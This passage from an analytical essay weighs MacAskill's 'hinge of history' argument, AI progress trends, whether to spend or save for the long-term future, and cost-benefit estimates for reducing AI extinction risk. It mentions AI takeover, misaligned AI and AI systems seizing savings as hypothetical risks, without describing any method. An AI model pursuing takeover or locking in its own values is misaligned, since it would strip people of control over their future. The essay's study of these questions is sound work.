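Faster progress also doesn't automatically make the dangerous period safer. If the danger comes from the technologies people invent, and AI squeezes ten centuries of invention into one without making each technology any more or less dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving them all is the same as its chance of surviving ten ordinary centuries, or 11% at a risk of 20% per century. The dangerous period would end sooner, but humanity would be more likely to survive it only if AI also made each invention less dangerous. AI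 could instead make each one more dangerous, because institutions would have a tenth of the time to respond.

A single controlling entity would need enough power to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous weapon for as long as civilisation lasts, and it could use that power to impose its own values for just as long. The most direct route to very low extinction risk is therefore also a route to value lock-in, and its success would depend on who or what is in control. International agreements might spread the power more widely, but countries would have to set them up before one country or company became strong enough to ignore them.

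These replies make a time of perils more plausible than it would be without AI, but they don't show that later risk would be low enough to support the largest estimates of what is at stake.

### Doubt about the superintelligence story

MacAskill uses the hinge claim to question Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. Anyone who accepts that account has to treat the arrival of superintelligence as the decisive moment in history, and can't hold the weaker view that the present is one of several important periods. MacAskill argues that if it is hard to believe we are among the most influential people ever, we have to doubt an account that implies we are.

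In 2020 he thought the evidence for the account was far too weak to overcome his low prior. The arguments were informal and mostly didn't rely on data or well-understood physical mechanisms. Few outside critics had examined them closely. He saw little reason to give the arguments much more weight than a single well-run randomised trial, which provides far weaker evidence than the Bayes factor of about ten million in his example.

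The logic is sound, but it leaves open which part of the story to doubt. To conclude that people today are pivotal, one must believe that superintelligence will determine the course of the future, that it will arrive soon, and that people now can knowingly affect the result. Someone could keep the first belief but expect superintelligence in a thousand years. The low prior would then count against its arrival in this century, and evidence about the pace of AI progress would be directly relevant.

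### Evidence that this period is pivotal

MacAskill's strongest argument in favor of the hinge claim in 2020 was that economic growth is unusually fast. Such growth can't last, so few centuries can have it, and a period of rapid invention is a likely time to discover the most important technologies. MacAskill says that anyone who thinks there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should put at least a 10% chance on it falling within about 10,000 years of unusual growth.

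Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, the 10% gives each century 0.1%, which is already a thousand times higher than a prior of one in a million. If AI progress showed that the critical technologies will arrive this century, the whole 10% would apply to it. Getting from one in a million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 110,000. We can reach that by combining features of the present that almost no other century can share, without needing a single spectacular observation.

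MacAskill objected in 2020 that such features don't distinguish this century from the next few. Recent AI trends distinguish it better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the computation used to train leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. If such trends continue until AI systems do as much research as humans, the paper projects that AI research effort will keep growing by at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The paper concludes that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

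The paper estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other resources, probably within a decade. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that this limit makes the next five or ten years special, because AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He also said that models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research and that automating AI research was in sight.

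This evidence mainly concerns *when* powerful AI will arrive. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will overtake human research this century, a 20% chance that this would lock in the long-run future, and a 25% chance that, if it did, people now could knowingly improve the outcome. The probability of all three is 4%. Certainty about the first would raise it only to 5%. Faster computers and higher test scores can't raise it much further, because most of the remaining doubt is about lock-in and what people can do about it.

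Other kinds of evidence could raise or lower the Bayes factor *K* substantially:

- Experiments on whether AI systems keep their goals through further training and copying, since permanent values would make lock-in possible.
- Measurements of how much AI speeds up research as a whole, including the slow parts such as physical experiments.
- Cases where a safety method developed in advance worked, or failed, on much more capable systems.
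- The track record of the people and methods that identify turning points.

Neither the number of future lives nor a more vivid description of how a takeover might happen changes *K*. Evidence that we live early in history doesn't help distinguish this century from the next. We also can't count the same trend repeatedly. If one test result is three times as likely in a pivotal period, ten independent results like it would have a combined factor of about 59,000. But if ten tests all improve because companies are training larger models, their combined factor might not be much above 3.

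Expert estimates of risk have this problem too. *High risk, low reward* cites a 2008 Oxford conference whose participants gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord's 2020 figure of one in six for existential catastrophe is similar, although deep learning had transformed AI in the meantime. The two figures measure slightly different things, but their closeness suggests that such estimates depend more on general judgement than on recent evidence.

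Opinions also spread within small communities. In February 2026 MacAskill surveyed 16 people at the Existential Security Summit about where a highly capable person should work. Their combined ranking put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. Hutchinson welcomes some of the shift towards dangers other than extinction, partly because alignment looks more promising now that AI systems understand vague human requests fairly well. But she worries that she is also deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding its reasons. If many people adopt a view by deferring to one another, their agreement adds little to *K*.

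There are also serious reasons to expect slower change. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, do not share many of his present views. They tend to start from long-run trends, and the pace of technological progress has been fairly stable for a century. Some research can't go much faster, even with cleverer researchers. An ideal trial of how early diet affects lifespan would take about 70 years, and new drugs would still need human trials and regulatory approval. If these bottlenecks dominate, the decisive period may last for centuries, and people living later in it may understand it better than we do.

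### What MacAskill thinks now

MacAskill has changed his mind about how to judge the question. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing two ways of reasoning. One is to assume that the present is an ordinary time and that broad trends will continue. The other is to study how particular developments work, which led some people to take COVID-19 seriously when cases were still few. He thinks the second approach has produced better predictions about the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI.

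This matters for *K* because MacAskill's earlier guess of one false alarm in a hundred centuries limited it to about 100. A better method, with one false alarm in a thousand centuries, would allow a factor of up to 1,000. But four successes over a few years can't establish a false alarm rate that low. MacAskill chose the examples in hindsight and says he wishes he had made the comparison more formally. Predicting the price of solar panels is also very different from predicting which century will decide the fate of the galaxy.

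His newer claims do not quite reverse his old verdict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the coming decisions "forks in the road of human progress", and argues that they include much more than whether AI is aligned. Such decisions need not matter more than every later one. He also puts the chance of an event by 2100 that changes the long-term value of civilisation at more than 50%, whereas his earlier range of 0.1% to 1% was for people alive now being among the most influential ever. Someone could accept both estimates if they expected even greater opportunities later, or thought that almost nobody today could influence the event. Still, he has moved a long way from treating the importance of the present as improbable, and he now recommends preparing for AI immediately.

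### Spending now or saving

MacAskill favours saving by default because money invested at a real return of 5% a year grows 17,000-fold over 200 years. If the return is one percentage point higher than economic growth, the money's share of the world economy also grows sevenfold. However, he discounts later spending for the chance that humanity dies out or locks in its values before the money is spent.

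Extinction risk alone is a weak reason to spend now. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving for two centuries, so money invested for that long would still grow about 11,000-fold in expectation. Even with a 99% chance that nobody would be alive, or able, to spend the money, the expected growth would be 170-fold.

That calculation treats a dollar as equally useful whenever someone can spend it. Suppose instead there is a 99% chance that AI will soon settle the long-run future, leaving saved money useless. In the other 1% of cases, nothing special happens, and a dollar does as much good in 200 years as it does today. Saving is then better only if a dollar spent now does less than about 170 times as much good in the first case as in the second. If a well-chosen project can affect the whole long-run future, the ratio could easily be higher. The choice therefore depends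 on the chance that the opportunity will pass and on how much more people can achieve now than at an ordinary time.

Some opportunities seem especially likely to be lost if people wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people could leave many problems to aligned superintelligence, but that agreements to share power have to come before anyone has overwhelming power. Governments change slowly, so they need to prepare before the decisions become urgent. Money saved until 2226 would come too late to help countries reach a treaty they needed in the 2030s, however much it had grown.

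Money saved for only ten years at 5% a year grows by 63%, so someone who expects the decisive choices within a decade gains little financially by waiting. They also lose little if they expect to know much more by then, and spending early with a poor understanding can waste money or do harm. But rapid change makes long-term projects harder to plan, which MacAskill thinks reduces the advantage of people who care about the distant future.

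AI also makes the return on savings harder to predict. If machines replace most workers, a larger share of income may go to the owners of capital, and savings could grow much faster than 5% a year. Savers could also lose everything if a government or an AI system seized their savings. And if everyone with the same aims saved, the best projects might not be able to use all the money well when it arrived. If the good done grew only with the square root of spending, 17,000 times as much money would do about 130 times as much good.

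### A case that counts only people alive today

The case for reducing AI risk doesn't have to depend on future people. About eight billion people are alive now, so lowering the near-term risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. GiveWell estimates that bed nets save a life for about $5,000, so an effort that achieved this reduction for less than $400 billion would compete with some of the best work in global health.

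This calculation avoids most of the dispute about priors because it doesn't include the length of the future, which is what would make our influence improbable. Thorstad shows that when the value lies in future centuries and every century carries the same risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is equally valuable whether the risk is high or low. That doesn't hold when we count only people alive now. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk saves 160 million expected lives, while removing a tenth of a 0.1% risk saves 800,000. High risk in later centuries doesn't cancel this gain, because most of these people will die within the century anyway.

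However, a takeover might not kill everyone. If one takeover in five would kill everyone and the rest would kill nobody, lowering the chance of takeover by one percentage point would save 16 million expected lives instead of 80 million. Counting only lives leaves out the survivors' freedom, which they might value highly.

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on reducing risks to life. They estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, and convert it into a value per life saved. If a thousand people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one in a thousand chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life in expectation. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) and conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to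 the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think that a policy based on this analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the value of the distant future, and that voters would find it easier to accept.

Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. If that risk were spread over two decades, spending about 5% of output a year to avoid it could be worthwhile. Jones then models the tradeoff between consumption and the chance of survival. Under most of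 the assumptions he tries, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk, even if he places no value on future generations.

One objection to both studies is that values per life come from choices about small risks, and people can't pay more than they have to avoid large ones. Jones's model partly meets this objection, because as people give up more consumption, what they have left becomes more valuable. The political problem that Thorstad raised about safety spending in general also applies here, since each government would prefer others to pay.

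The hardest number to estimate is how much risk the money would remove. If $100 billion lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save eight million lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is cheap by the standards of government policy, but 2.5 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. If it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, each life would cost $1.25 million. Many rich countries would still pay that, but a charity with cheaper ways to save lives would not.
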